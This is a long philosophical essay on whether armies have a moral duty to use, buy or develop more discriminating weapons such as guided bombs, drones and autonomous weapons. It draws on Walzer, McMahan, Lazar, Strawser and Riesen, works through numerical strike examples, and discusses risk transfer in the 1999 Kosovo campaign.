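# Whether militaries have a moral duty to adopt more discriminating weapons

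## What makes a weapon discriminating, and what a duty to adopt one would be

Armed forces can usually choose which weapon to use against a target, and that choice can determine how many bystanders die. A weapon is discriminating if, as used, it lets the attacker hit the military target while harming fewer civilians than the alternatives would. Guided bombs are the familiar example. After the air campaigns against Iraq in 1991 and Yugoslavia in 1999, lawyers began asking whether a military that has such bombs must use them. Others have since asked the same about armed drones, and the question now extends to autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human input once activated.

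### Three rules on conduct in war

The debate relies on three rules. Under the rule of distinction, attackers may aim only at combatants and military objects, not at civilians or civilian objects. The rule also protects fighters who are *hors de combat* (out of the fight through surrender, capture, wounds or sickness). Proportionality forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Precautions in attack requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify targets, and to choose means and methods that minimise civilian harm.

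All three are part of international humanitarian law, the body of law that governs fighting. According to *Principles and rules of international humanitarian law*, a short guide to the law on explosive weapons in towns, the first two are absolute, while the third requires only what is feasible. Even so, *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* explains that a commander may attack knowing that civilians will die, provided the target is military, the attacker has kept the harm to civilians as low as possible and that harm is proportionate to the military gain.

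Precautions matter most for the choice of weapon. Suppose a commander can destroy a rocket launcher with either of two bombs, and expects the first to kill four people who live nearby and the second to kill one. If four deaths would not be excessive given what the launcher is doing, either bomb is proportionate. But the duty to take precautions rules out the first bomb if the second is available and would destroy the launcher. The law professor Oren Gross stresses in *The New Way of War* (2016) that soldiers must take feasible precautions even against harm that is already proportionate. Much of the case for a duty to adopt better weapons depends on how far this requirement extends.

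Each of the rules has a legal version and a moral one, and the two can differ. The law gives both sides in a war the same permissions, whoever started it. In *Handle With Care*, the philosopher Linda Eggert (2022) points out that Russian soldiers in Ukraine therefore act lawfully when they kill civilians as a side effect, provided the deaths are necessary and proportionate to the military advantage Russia gains. Eggert thinks this is morally absurd, because no harm is proportionate to an unjust aim. But Eggert accepts that the law has good reasons to be lenient, since soldiers often cannot tell whose cause is just, and some fight under duress or because someone lied to them. Because law and morality differ here, a more discriminating weapon could make an unjust army's killing lawful without making it right, which is why philosophers tend to state the duty only for just wars.

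### Three ways for a strike to go wrong

People who call a weapon "precise" may mean that it lands where the attacker aimed it, that its effects stay close to where it lands, or that the attacker aimed at the right target. A weapon can be precise in one or two of these senses and still kill the wrong people.

The standard measure of accuracy is the circular error probable (CEP), the radius of the circle within which half the bombs should fall. In a guest post for Just Security, Gross gives a CEP of at least 305 metres for a fighter-bomber in a 40-degree dive in the autumn of 1944, and about 3 metres for the precision weapons of 1991 and 1999. If misses scatter around the aim point in the usual bell-shaped way, the chance that a bomb falls within a distance *r* of it is 1 − 2^(−(*r*/CEP)²). For a target ten metres in radius, the 1944 pilot's chance of a hit is roughly one in 1,300 at best,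 and it would take at least 930 or so bombs to get an even chance of a single hit. The guided bomb hits more than 99 times in 100. In a town, the unguided bombs that miss fall on people. Gross describes how armies long made up for poor accuracy by firing more projectiles and making each one more lethal, so the misses did more damage too.

A large guided bomb can land exactly on a sniper's window and still level the block, because its blast is far larger than the target. *Principles and rules of international humanitarian law* warns that big munitions of this kind risk breaking the law even when they are precision-guided. The effects may also extend well beyond the blast, for instance when a strike cuts the water or power that a hospital depends on. Better accuracy helps here only indirectly, by allowing an attacker who expects to hit to choose a smaller warhead, and it doesn't ensure that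 the attacker will choose one.

An accurate strike can also kill the wrong people when the intelligence is bad. A bomb can hit the intended house, with the blast contained within its walls, and kill a family who should never have been targeted. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ray Ramos (2026) describes a similar mistake during a firefight in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in on his Ranger platoon, snipers with high-power scopes reported movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, and two Rangers were wounded. More accurate rifles would not have prevented this mistake, and similar mistakes also harm civilians.

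New weapons tend to improve some of these parts but not others. Guidance kits improve a bomb's accuracy. Drones may improve identification, since a crew can watch a target for hours or days before firing. But Gross also cites a warning that drone video may be too poor for an operator to recognise a face with reasonable certainty.

How discriminating a weapon is also depends heavily on where it is used. Against troops spread over an area with no civilians in it, pinpoint accuracy spares nobody. In a dense city, a helicopter's unguided cannon may do better than a laser-guided missile, because dust and glass interfere with the laser spot that guides the missile. *Bombs, Bots* gives the example of an autonomous anti-tank weapon that might be very discriminating in open country but elsewhere attack civilian construction vehicles that resemble its targets. So a sensible duty could not simply require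 militaries to use whichever weapon is most accurate on paper.

### How much the human does

Weapons also differ in how much of an attack people carry out themselves. With a precision-guided munition (a bomb, shell or missile that steers itself or that someone steers to its aim point), a person has usually picked the target and the machine does the flying. A remotely piloted drone still has a crew, but they work away from danger. By one account that Gross cites, operating a Predator or Reaper, two American models, takes about thirty people, and analysing what it sends back takes another eighty.

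AI decision-support systems are newer. They propose or rank targets, or estimate harm, for a human who formally decides. A person who approves a long list of suggestions with no time to check them may be deciding little. Still, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, does not count such software as an autonomous weapon when there is a human decision-maker.

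Autonomous weapons differ from other weapons in how they come to fire. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), a human activates the weapon, which then applies force when its sensor readings match a general "target profile", such as that of a type of military vehicle. The sensors may detect heat, shape, speed or a radar signal, for example. With other weapons, an operator sets the specific place and moment at which force should occur, as the campaign group Stop Killer Robots notes in *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems*.

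Weapons in this class differ in how much control they leave to humans. The philosopher Erich Riesen explains the differences in *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022), using a loop from military writing: observe, orient, decide, act. When a human is "in the loop", a person decides whom to target. The US Navy's Aegis defence system has a mode in which it can run the whole loop by itself while a person "on the loop" watches and can call it off. Israel's Harpy, which circles over an area looking for enemy radars, has a setting in which it needs no supervision, leaving the human "out of the loop".

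Little of this is new. Most navies have had close-in guns that shoot down incoming missiles for decades. Anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals, also fit the usual definitions of an autonomous weapon, as do landmines, which the ICRC treats as unsophisticated autonomous weapons. Such weapons don't require artificial intelligence, and air-defence systems generally run on simple rules. Most of them, apart from mines, have stayed fairly uncontroversial because militaries use them against missiles, radars and warships, mostly away from civilians, and almost always with an operator who can step in. The ICRC worries that this is changing as states invest in weapons that are mobile, attack rather than defend, and can strike a wider range of targets.

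It is disputed whether such a weapon "decides" anything. The ICRC says that a human always makes the decision to attack, by launching the weapon, and Riesen likewise describes autonomous weapons as extensions of human agency. Critics reply, in effect, that someone who launches a weapon without knowing whom it will hit has not decided to kill that person. Much of the later argument depends on which description is right.

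### To use, to buy, to develop

A duty to adopt more discriminating weapons could mean at least three things. One is that commanders must use such a weapon when it is already in the arsenal. This duty is the easiest to defend, because the weapon exists and leaving it in the depot leads to more deaths. But it may not require an army to use up its guided bombs before turning to unguided ones, since a commander who saves some guided bombs for next month's fight in a city may spare more civilians overall.

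A duty to buy more discriminating weapons falls on governments, which could spend the money on other things. Gross asks whether it should matter why a rich state has gone without such weapons, for example because it objects to them, expects no war, or prefers to spend on civilian needs. If only states that own accurate weapons have to use them, states have an incentive to avoid the duty by never buying any. That gives some reason to think a duty to use these weapons requires some duty to buy them, though it doesn't show that every state must do so.

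The duty to develop is the most speculative of the three, because nobody can be sure whether a weapon that hasn't been built yet will be discriminating, or who will copy it. Riesen's claim here is suitably modest. He argues that if a technology might seriously reduce the risks soldiers face, there are strong reasons to spend some time and money on it.

Any of these duties would be unusual. The rules on weapons are mostly prohibitions, above all the ban on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, and an army can obey a prohibition by not using the weapon. Gross observes that a duty to use a weapon is harder to specify in advance. It depends on what other weapons are available and who is near the target, and it changes whenever someone invents something better. It is also conditional, because nobody has to use any weapon at all and an army can always comply by calling off the attack.

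Most defenders also treat the duty as *pro tanto*, meaning it has real weight but stronger moral reasons can outweigh it. Someone who has promised to meet a friend, for example, should break the promise to help at a car crash, but still owes the friend an explanation. Similarly, a commander might rightly use a cruder weapon because waiting for the better one would let a massacre go ahead. The civilians' claim to the better weapon would still count, and it would justify asking afterwards why that weapon was so far away.

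### The main positions

The first position is that militaries have this duty. Gross derives it from what attackers owe to civilians. The philosopher Bradley Strawser derives a duty to use drones from the principle of unnecessary risk, under which those who give orders must not expose soldiers to lethal risk that the just task does not require. The two arguments can support different choices when making a military's own soldiers safer makes civilians less safe, which is called risk transfer.

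Riesen extends the duty to autonomous weapons. Riesen argues that states would be obliged to deploy them once they follow the laws of war as reliably as human-controlled systems do on average, because they would spare soldiers trauma and guilt as well as death. The weapons would not have to be more discriminating than human-controlled systems, only equally so, and Riesen allows that other considerations might still outweigh the obligation. Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, defend the weaker claim that using such weapons can be morally permissible. Strawser thinks the principled objections to autonomous weapons are strong enough to override his own principle.

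On a third view, the need to preserve soldiers' character limits the duty. Good soldiers need the martial virtues of courage, mercy, justice and practical wisdom, and people keep these virtues by exercising them. If machines take over the hard judgments, soldiers may lose the ability to make them, which is called moral deskilling.

The last position is that handing the decision to kill to a machine is wrong whatever the results. In one version, reported by Eggert, letting an algorithm kill people violates their dignity so gravely that no good result could justify it. *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), on the ICRC's Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog, calls for a ban on autonomous weapons directed at people. The ban would not cover a ship's gun that shoots at missiles. A related worry is the responsibility gap, which arises when no person can fairly be held responsible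 for a wrongful harm. Many critics would settle for meaningful human control, which requires that humans understand and influence a weapon enough to answer for each use of force.

Ramos's objection sounds similar but is about what autonomous weapons can do. Ramos argues that they cannot judge what they see in close combat on the ground, but grants that they may work in the open sky or at sea, and would gladly have had AI flag the contradictions in the reports that day in 2009. Evidence that autonomous weapons could make such judgments in close combat would weaken Ramos's objection but not the objection from dignity.

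## The argument from what is owed to civilians

The main argument for the duty begins with the people near the target. It can be set out in four steps:

1. Civilians have a claim not to be killed, and they keep it even if they live or work near a military target.
2. An attacker who kills civilians as a side effect of hitting a target therefore needs a justification for killing them.
3. The attacker has no such justification if another means would have achieved the same aim with less harm to civilians, at a reasonable cost.
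4. So an attacker who can use a more discriminating weapon at a reasonable cost must either use it or call off the attack.

Few people in this debate reject the first two steps. The political theorist Michael Walzer holds in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) that civilians become liable to attack only by contributing to the fighting, not by being near it. Most of the disagreement is about the third step, especially the words "same aim" and "reasonable cost".

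A case of self-defence shows why the third step is plausible. In *Necessity in Self-Defense and War* (2012), the philosopher Seth Lazar imagines a defender who can save himself and nine others by shooting an attacker in either the arm or the leg. Both wounds would be equally bad for the attacker, but the leg shot might also hit a bystander. The leg shot may be proportionate, since saving ten people could well be worth an injury to one bystander, but it is still wrong because the arm shot would save the same ten people without that risk. A commander faces the same choice when either of two bombs would achieve the same goal but one puts civilians at greater risk.

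Lazar adds that the test depends on what the defender could reasonably have known. Someone who kills an attacker without knowing that a hidden button would have raised a barrier between them has not used unnecessary force in the morally relevant sense. Likewise, a commander who had no way of knowing that a better bomb was available has not wronged the people the cruder one killed.

In practice, two weapons rarely achieve exactly the same thing. One hits more often, works in fog, or lets the crew stay further away. Thomas Hurka's *Proportionality and Necessity* (2008) suggests a way to compare such weapons by treating necessity as a comparative version of proportionality. Applied to weapons, this means that the additional deaths from the cruder weapon can be justified only by some additional good that it does.

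### Double effect and Walzer's second intention

The traditional way to justify side-effect killing is the doctrine of double effect. Philosophers usually credit it to Thomas Aquinas, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*. Aquinas argued that a person may kill an assailant if the aim is to survive rather than to kill, and if the force is no more than survival requires. In Walzer's statement of the doctrine for war, an attack that will kill civilians is permissible on four conditions:

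- It is a legitimate act of war.
- Its direct effect, such as destroying military supplies, is morally acceptable.
- The attacker aims only at that effect, so that the civilian deaths are neither a goal nor a means to one.
- The good effect is good enough to compensate for the deaths.

The doctrine of double effect explains why many people condemn a bomber who kills civilians to break the enemy's morale but not one who hits a munitions factory and expects the same number of civilians to die.

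The doctrine of double effect gives much less guidance on which bomb to use on the factory. A commander who chooses the less discriminating of two bombs can meet all four conditions, as long as destroying the factory justifies the deaths. One Catholic formulation adds that anyone who can achieve the good effect without the bad one should do so. Read literally, this applies only when the commander can avoid the deaths entirely, but usually a commander can only reduce them.

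Walzer objects that the doctrine of double effect makes killing civilians too easy to justify. Soldiers in battle are thinking about the enemy, so it takes no effort not to intend civilian deaths, and he considers proportionality a weak constraint. He gives an example from the memoir of Frank Richards, a British private in the First World War. Richards and another soldier were clearing cellars in a French village by throwing bombs into them. They shouted down one cellar twice, heard nothing, and were about to pull the pins when a young woman called out. Her family had been too frightened to answer. Double effect would have allowed the two men to throw the bombs without shouting, because many cellars hid German soldiers and the men did not want to kill civilians. Shouting also put them at risk, since any Germans inside could have come out firing. Walzer still thinks Richards did only what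 people should expect of a soldier.

Walzer therefore rewrites the third condition. The attacker must intend not only to hit the target but also to reduce the foreseeable harm to civilians as far as possible, "accepting costs to himself". Civilians have a right to "due care", and how much care is due depends on the importance of the target, the urgency of the moment and the technology available. The inclusion of technology implies that a strike that showed due care in 1944 might not show it today, because the attacker now has better options.

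Walzer limits the risk that soldiers must accept to spare civilians. He sets the limit roughly where more risk would almost certainly doom the operation or cause losses too heavy for it to be repeated. Free French pilots who bombed factories in occupied France flew very low, which was more dangerous for them but more accurate. Walzer does not think the Free French also had to give up bombing and send saboteurs on foot, since such raids would rarely have succeeded and could not have been sustained. At Vemork in Norway, where the Germans were making heavy water for atomic research, the Allies did choose saboteurs over bombers in 1943, largely to spare civilians. Thirty-four men died in the first attempt, and the second succeeded without casualties. After the Germans resumed production and tightened security, American planes bombed the plant and killed 22 Norwegian civilians. Walzer accepts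 that raid because sabotage was no longer a realistic option.

As Vemork shows, the alternative to a crude weapon may be a different method altogether. In *Just War Contra Drone Warfare*, Hall reports the philosopher Grégoire Chamayou's complaint that defenders of drones compare them with mass bombing, when they should compare them with other precise ways of killing. By Chamayou's figures, a Predator drone's Hellfire missile kills people within about 15 metres, and a grenade within about 3. But someone has to get close enough to throw the grenade, so the comparison again depends on how much risk soldiers must accept.

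One weakness of basing a duty about weapons on Walzer's revision is that it concerns what attackers intend, while the people near the target have the same complaint whatever the commander was thinking. If a commander uses the more discriminating bomb only because it was closer to hand, the civilians still get what they were due. Some critics of double effect hold that intentions bear on how well someone reasoned, not on whether the act was permissible. The duty would be easier to defend if it did not depend on the second intention.

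### Why killing weighs more than failing to protect

*The Just Distribution of Harm Between Combatants and Noncombatants* (McMahan 2010) offers one basis for this duty. Its argument covers only soldiers fighting a just war and relies on two ordinary ideas. One is that killing an innocent person is generally worse than letting one die. The other, which most people accept, is that it is wrong to save one's own life by doing something that will kill a bystander, even as a side effect. A soldier who chooses a less discriminating weapon because it is safer for the soldier does something similar.

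The other idea is that taking risks is part of a soldier's job. McMahan imagines a police officer who finds a gang beating someone. The officer can stop the attack unhurt but injure the victim, or stop it without hurting the victim and suffer a smaller injury himself. It seems that the officer should take the injury, though a passer-by who stepped in would not have to. McMahan thinks most soldiers are in the officer's position, including most conscripts if their conscription is just.

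On this view, some civilians can have a stronger claim to be spared than others. People whom a war is protecting may have to bear some of its risks, if the war still leaves them safer overall. Neutral civilians, and most civilians on the enemy's side, get no such benefit and have the strongest claim to be spared. So the case for the more discriminating weapon is strongest when the people near the target have nothing to gain from the attack. Soldiers still owe a great deal to the people they are protecting, because not killing them is part of a soldier's job.

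In *Sparing Civilians* (2015), Lazar argues that killing civilians is worse than killing soldiers, for several reasons that Peter Tramel (2017) sets out in a review of the book. Killing soldiers is more often necessary to win, and those who kill civilians usually do it to put pressure on a government, which uses the victims as tools. These two reasons apply mainly to deliberate attacks and add little to the case for more discriminating weapons. The others support that case better. Civilians are more vulnerable and less able to defend themselves, while soldiers take on the role of standing between the enemy and civilians. Killing civilians also carries a greater risk of killing someone innocent. In a companion article (2015), Lazar argues that killing an innocent person is worse the more likely it was, when the killer acted, that the victim would be innocent, and someone who bombs a block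 of flats can be close to certain of this.

### Two weapons

Suppose an army needs to carry out 100 strikes. Using weapon A is expected to kill 80 civilians in total, and using weapon B is expected to kill 30. If the weapons are otherwise identical, the army must use B, even if 80 deaths would be proportionate to what the strikes achieve, because nothing justifies the additional 50.

Suppose B costs $100,000 more per strike. Using it for every strike costs an extra $10 million, or $200,000 for each life spared, but the cost per life depends on the target. Suppose half the targets are in towns, where A kills 1.5 civilians per strike and B kills 0.55, and half are in open country, where A kills 0.1 and B kills 0.05. The overall averages are still 0.8 and 0.3. Using B only in the towns spares 47.5 people for $5 million, or about $105,000 each. Using it in open country as well spares another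 2.5 people for another $5 million, or $2 million each. The duty to use B is very hard to escape in the towns. It is weaker in open country, though a government that pays $2 million per life for safer roads at home would struggle to call that price unreasonable. At $100 million a strike, the duty to use B in open country would surely lapse.

The calculation changes if B puts soldiers in danger, for example because a spotter has to stand near the target to guide the weapon in. If the spotter has a 1 in 100 chance of dying in each strike, the army should expect to lose one soldier and spare 50 civilians over 100 strikes. Both Walzer and McMahan would very probably require B. At 1 in 10, ten soldiers die to spare those 50 civilians, and Walzer's answer depends on whether the army could sustain the campaign at that rate. At 1 in 2, one soldier dies for every civilian spared. McMahan's reasoning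 still seems to support B if the civilians are bystanders, since a soldier may not kill a bystander to save himself. But he allows an exception when losing the soldiers would mean losing the war and, in the end, more innocent deaths. The answer is less clear when more soldiers would die than civilians would be spared. McMahan asks whether soldiers must accept four deaths among themselves to avoid killing a couple of civilians, and says that just war theory needs a new principle for such questions.

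B might also fail more often than A. In his paper on necessity, Lazar criticises the usual definitions for leaving this out, using the example of a defender whose gentler option works half the time and whose lethal option works nine times in ten. If B and A have those same odds, and the army can strike again after a miss, destroying a target with B takes two strikes on average and kills 0.6 civilians. With A it takes about 1.1 strikes and kills about 0.9. B is still better unless its success rate falls below about 34 per cent.

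If the army has only one chance to strike, the result can reverse. Suppose the target is a rocket launcher about to kill ten people in a nearby town. With A, the expected deaths are 0.8 from the strike and 1 in the town from the chance of a miss, or 1.8 in all. With B, they are 0.3 and 5, or 5.3. The enemy would be responsible for the deaths in the town, so on McMahan's view they should count for less than those the army causes. But even if each civilian the army kills counts double, A is better until B's success rate reaches 80 per cent, so below that rate the army has no duty to use B for this strike.

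### From using to buying and developing

Nothing so far shows that a state must own weapon B. The third step of the argument is about what an attacker can do, and a commander with only A in the depot can't use B. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes in its discussion of Walzer, whether someone has minimised harm depends on the options available at the time. Oren Gross likewise observes in his post for Just Security that armies with more accurate weapons may have heavier responsibilities. A duty to buy therefore needs two more premises:

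5. People who expect that they will have to endanger others must take reasonable steps beforehand to keep the danger low.
6. The state expects to fight near civilians, and buying the more discriminating weapon is a reasonable step towards killing fewer of them.

The fifth premise is familiar from civilian life. Walzer compares due care in war to what a gas company owes the people whose street it digs up. Never having bought a leak detector would be a poor excuse for an explosion. The sixth premise is an empirical claim, and it will be false of a state with good reason to expect no war.

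A duty to develop such weapons is harder to establish, because it also requires these:

7. Research has a good enough chance of producing a weapon that would be more discriminating in actual use.
8. The civilians it would spare are not outweighed by the harm that would follow from its existence, such as its spread to other armies or more frequent use of force.

These conditions can greatly weaken the case. If a research programme has a one in five chance of producing B, the expected saving over 100 strikes falls from 50 lives to 10. And if having B led the army to carry out 267 strikes instead of the 100 it would have carried out with A, about as many civilians would die as before. Whether armies behave this way has to be judged from the record of precision warfare. The argument from civilians' claims can at most show that a state has reason to look for better weapons, and that this reason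 is stronger the more the state expects to fight in towns.

### Objections

Someone who accepts all this might still object that the money could save more lives elsewhere. Suppose the $10 million for weapon B would save 2,000 children if the government spent it on vaccines, whereas the weapon would spare only 50 people. But the army would kill those 50 people itself, while the government would only be failing to save the children. A haulage firm can't skip brake repairs and give the savings to a hospital, even if the hospital would save more people than the lorries would kill. *Proportionality and Necessity in Jus in Bello* (McMahan, 2016) allows that harming innocent people can be justified when it is necessary to prevent substantially greater harm to others. But a government hardly ever needs to use the cruder bomb to pay for vaccines, since it can find the money in many other places, including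 by fighting less.

The objection does succeed when the alternative is another way for the same army to kill fewer civilians. If $10 million spent on surveillance would cut A's toll from 80 to 20, the army should buy the surveillance, because the choice is then between killing more people and killing fewer. The army owes it to civilians to take care not to kill them, but that duty doesn't entitle them to any particular piece of equipment.

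Precision is pointless where there are no civilians, as in Walzer's examples of the desert and the sea. Defenders of the duty can accept this, but it affects what militaries should buy. A navy that expects to fight far from shore has much less reason to pay for more discriminating weapons than an army that expects to fight in cities. Enemy soldiers have some claims too. McMahan thinks it can be disproportionate to kill a soldier who is morally innocent and almost certain to contribute nothing significant, when capturing him would be enough. But this would support weapons that let soldiers take prisoners, and the case for those needs a separate argument.

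Unjust wars pose a more serious problem. If Eggert is right that no harm is proportionate to an unjust aim, an aggressor's strike is wrong whether it kills 0.3 civilians or 0.8. The aggressor should stop fighting, so it seems odd to tell it to buy more discriminating weapons. But people can have duties about how they do things they shouldn't do at all. A drunk driver, for example, should still keep the headlights on. In his entry on war for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lazar similarly says that soldiers on the unjust side should usually stop fighting, but if they won't, they do better to attack soldiers than civilians. Likewise, they do better to use the more discriminating of the weapons they already have.

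The reply works less well for buying and developing weapons. Better weapons might help an aggressor win, or make its war easier to justify at home, so an outsider who sold B to an aggressor could not defend the sale only by citing the 50 civilians B might spare. But there is a practical reason for the duty to use B to cover every army. As McMahan points out, soldiers fighting unjust wars almost always believe that their cause is just. They would therefore think that a rule for just armies applied to them, and if they followed it, fewer civilians would die.

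The last objection is that the duty demands too much. An army could nearly always find a method that would kill fewer people. It could wait another week, send in a patrol, or delay the attack until a weapon C exists that kills 0.1 civilians per strike. Lazar notes that a well-placed shot could in principle stop almost any attacker without killing them, and that a test based on all the facts would therefore lead quickly to pacifism. Without a limit on the burdens it imposes, the duty would rule out almost every attack near civilians, even in defence against a genocide.

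This is why the third step includes the words "at a reasonable cost", and why Lazar ties necessity to the evidence the defender has. Armies might then call every cost unreasonable, but Walzer's limit gives them less room to do so than it may seem, since others can check a general's claim that a precaution would doom an operation. However, the limit concerns only risk to soldiers, so it doesn't help a finance ministry decide how much to pay for weapon B. Lazar says in his encyclopedia entry that soldiers must reduce the risk to innocent people until going further would be unreasonably costly to the soldiers themselves. He admits that this point is very hard to calculate, but thinks it lies well beyond what armies now accept.

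A limit on the sacrifice required to spare civilians does not guarantee that every just war can be fought permissibly. McMahan considers a state that can avoid defeat only by demanding more sacrifice from its soldiers than it has a right to, or by killing more innocent people abroad than is permissible. He concludes that the only permissible option for such a state is to lose.

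## The argument from soldiers' safety, and where it conflicts with civilians' safety

Commanders also have a duty to protect the soldiers they send out, and this can require them to adopt particular weapons. In *Moral Predators* (2010), Bradley Strawser argues that militaries with a just cause must use drones where they can. The conclusion surprised Strawser, who had served eight years in the US Air Force and recalls in a UConn Today profile, *Zeroing in on Drones*, that he was suspicious of drones at first.

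### The principle of unnecessary risk

Strawser's case rests on the principle of unnecessary risk, which the military ethicist Peter Olsthoorn (2022), in *Killing from a Safe Distance*, quotes in full. It concerns a person, X, who orders someone else, Y, to achieve a good goal. Other things being equal, X must choose a means that:

- does not violate the demands of justice,
- does not make the world worse, and
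- does not put Y at risk of death, unless the risk helps to achieve the goal in some way that safer means cannot.

Hardly anyone objects to the argument from soldiers' safety as it stands. The philosopher Ryan Jenkins, in *The Ethics of Drone Strikes*, compares it to bomb disposal, where a police department that owns a robot shouldn't send a person to defuse the bomb by hand. Strawser sees the drone as the latest of many weapons, such as the spear, the gun, the tank and the plane, that have moved soldiers further from danger. He concludes that a military taking a just action must use drones instead of crewed aircraft whenever it can without a significant loss of capability.

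Two conditions limit this conclusion. The first is that the action must be just. Strawser's examples are Poland resisting Germany's invasion and Kuwait resisting Iraq's, and he had doubts about the CIA's use of drones to kill suspects. The Brooklyn Rail's *What's Not to Like About Targeted Killings?* (2016) also suggests that the obligation to keep soldiers out of danger is less compelling when their orders serve an unjust aim. The argument based on civilians' claims differs here, because even an aggressor kills fewer bystanders if it switches to a more discriminating bomb. Making its pilots safer, however, only makes it easier for the aggressor to go on attacking, and its duty to those pilots is to bring them home.

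The second condition is that the protection "does not interfere with the agent's ability to act justly". A drone would fail this condition if its crew couldn't tell fighters from civilians, however safe the crew were. Strawser thought drones met it. According to a blog post, *Review of Strawser's "Moral Predators"* (2024), he cited figures in which drones killed far fewer civilians per combatant than conventional forces did. He also said that drones fly lower than crewed aircraft, that crews can steer some missiles after launch, and that officers and lawyers can review every strike. If those claims were false, the duty would lapse. He accepted that militaries should give up drones if studies show that local people's anger at "cowardly" weapons makes it harder to win them over. Olsthoorn reports a Pakistani Taliban commander's boast that each drone attack brought him three or four suicide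 bombers, though a commander has reasons to exaggerate.

Strawser's own principle therefore puts justice ahead of soldiers' safety. But it doesn't specify how much risk justice requires soldiers to take, and most of the disagreement is about that.

Strawser did not extend the duty to autonomous weapons because he thought the objections to them overrode his principle. He recommended that Western nations continue with drones but ban the development of autonomous weapons, and he told UConn Today that a morally responsible human has to be involved. It is also unclear how much safer autonomy would make pilots who already fly drones remotely from Nevada.

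### Riesen's extension to guilt and trauma

Erich Riesen answers that soldiers risk depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress and guilt as well as death. Riesen therefore extends the principle so that a state should not expose its soldiers to unnecessary lethal, psychological or moral risk. Moral risk here means the chance of becoming culpable for a wrongful killing, which Riesen counts as bad for the culpable person.

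Drone crews do seem to suffer in this way. Olsthoorn cites Peter Lee, a former Royal Air Force chaplain who studied British Reaper teams and found that they may be less emotionally detached than the crew of a fast jet flying low over the enemy. This supports Riesen's point that a pilot can be out of range and still be harmed, but it poses a problem for Strawser. *Drones, Risk, and Moral Injury* argues that the case for sending drones to keep people out of harm's way is weaker if operators risk moral injury, meaning lasting distress at having done something they feel was wrong. Jenkins replies that drones surely harm their pilots less than crewed missions could harm the people on them. That is probably right where the enemy can shoot back effectively, but less obvious otherwise.

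The step from drones to autonomous weapons is harder to support. Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, disputes the assumption that distance and automation shield operators from guilt. Detailed sensor feeds can bring operators closer to the people they watch, and operators who are in no danger may lack the sense of moral permission that danger gives other soldiers. Some feel remorse even when they broke no rule and nobody holds them responsible. If so, soldiers may still feel guilty when a weapon makes the decision for them. However, this research is largely about people who watched their targets. A weapon that monitored targets automatically would spare soldiers from watching them, and it is hard to predict how the person who launched it would feel on learning whom it had killed.

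### A commander or a panel

Riesen supports the claim about moral risk with a thought experiment on the Blog of the APA. A senior terrorist is in a house with two other high-level targets and three civilians. The United States, fighting a just war, can attack only by drone and will lose track of the targets if they leave, but it has no reason to think they are an active threat. Either a senior commander decides alone, or a panel of four military ethicists, three civilians and four commanders decides by secret majority vote. Riesen assumes both are equally likely to decide correctly, then supposes both would wrongly approve the strike. Riesen prefers the panel because its members share the blame.

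The argument depends on Riesen's view that culpability, like pain, gets disproportionately worse as one person bears more of it, while its badness across people simply adds up. On this view, it is better for a hundred people to feel one unit of pain each than for one person to feel a hundred. Suppose, for illustration, that the badness of culpability for each person is the square of their share. If the commander carries 1 unit, the badness is 1. If eleven people carry 1/11 each, the badness is 1/121 for each of them, or about 0.09 in total.

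But this assumes that there is a fixed amount of blame to divide, which isn't usually true of group wrongdoing. If six people agree to push a man under a train, nobody thinks each of them is guilty of only a sixth of a murder. Suppose the panel votes six to five for the strike, and only the six are to blame. Each of their votes was decisive, since the strike would not have gone ahead without it. If each is as culpable as the commander would have been, the panel's total blame is six times the commander's. On the squaring assumption, the panel's total is lower than the commander's only if each of the six is less than about 41 per cent as culpable as the commander.

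The assumption that the two are equally likely to be right is also a problem, because people decide more carefully when they know they will have to answer for the result. Riesen accepts that spreading responsibility might lead drone pilots to kill wrongly more often, but replies that it can't change how an autonomous weapon behaves. He is right about the machine, but spreading responsibility can still make people less careful when they decide how thoroughly to test it and where to launch it, because they bear less of the blame.

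Riesen thinks blame belongs with commanders, companies and governments rather than young soldiers, and hopes it will move to them. Longo describes how it can be passed on again. Designers can say they built only an early framework, testers that they confirmed the system met its requirements, and managers that they relied on expert advice. The blame may still fall on the operator just for being nearest, which Longo calls a "moral crumple zone".

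If a contractor skimped on testing, it would be unjust to blame the 20-year-old who launched the weapon, and a system that blames the contractor is better. That justifies assigning blame accurately, but spreading it until nobody bears much of it is a way to evade responsibility. Sparing soldiers avoidable trauma is also a good aim, provided that civilians aren't harmed as a result.

Riesen's standard would sometimes allow militaries to protect soldiers by putting civilians at greater risk, because it only requires an autonomous weapon to match the average human-controlled system. An army whose crews are better than average would endanger civilians if it replaced those crews with a weapon that was only average.

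### Risk transfer over Kosovo

The sociologist Martin Shaw uses the term "risk transfer" for making soldiers safer by putting civilians at greater risk. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Risk, Military Ethics and Irregular Warfare* (2011) describes military ethics as largely a question of whether to place risk on combatants, non-combatants or the mission.

NATO's air campaign over Kosovo in 1999 is the standard example. Its pilots mostly stayed above about 15,000 feet, where most ground fire couldn't reach them. About 500 civilians died, and NATO lost nobody in combat. Olsthoorn reports that some 35 per cent of the bombs and missiles were "smart". He also cites the military ethicist Martin Cook's remark that the bombing would have been even more precise if the aircraft had flown lower, at greater risk. Flying lower may not always have helped, since a pilot who is dodging fire has less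 time to look at the target. But where Cook is right, flying high made NATO's pilots safer and put people on the ground in more danger.

One defence of NATO is that flying lower would have put the mission at risk. According to The Brooklyn Rail, the policy of keeping aircrew out of danger was explicit and was meant to head off opposition at home. If a few deaths among aircrew had turned voters against the war, the people it was meant to protect would have lost that protection, and Michael Walzer does not ask soldiers to take risks that would doom an operation. But the threat to the mission would have come from the attackers' own unwillingness to accept casualties. A government that cites its voters' unwillingness should at least have tried to change their minds before shifting the risk to civilians who had no vote.

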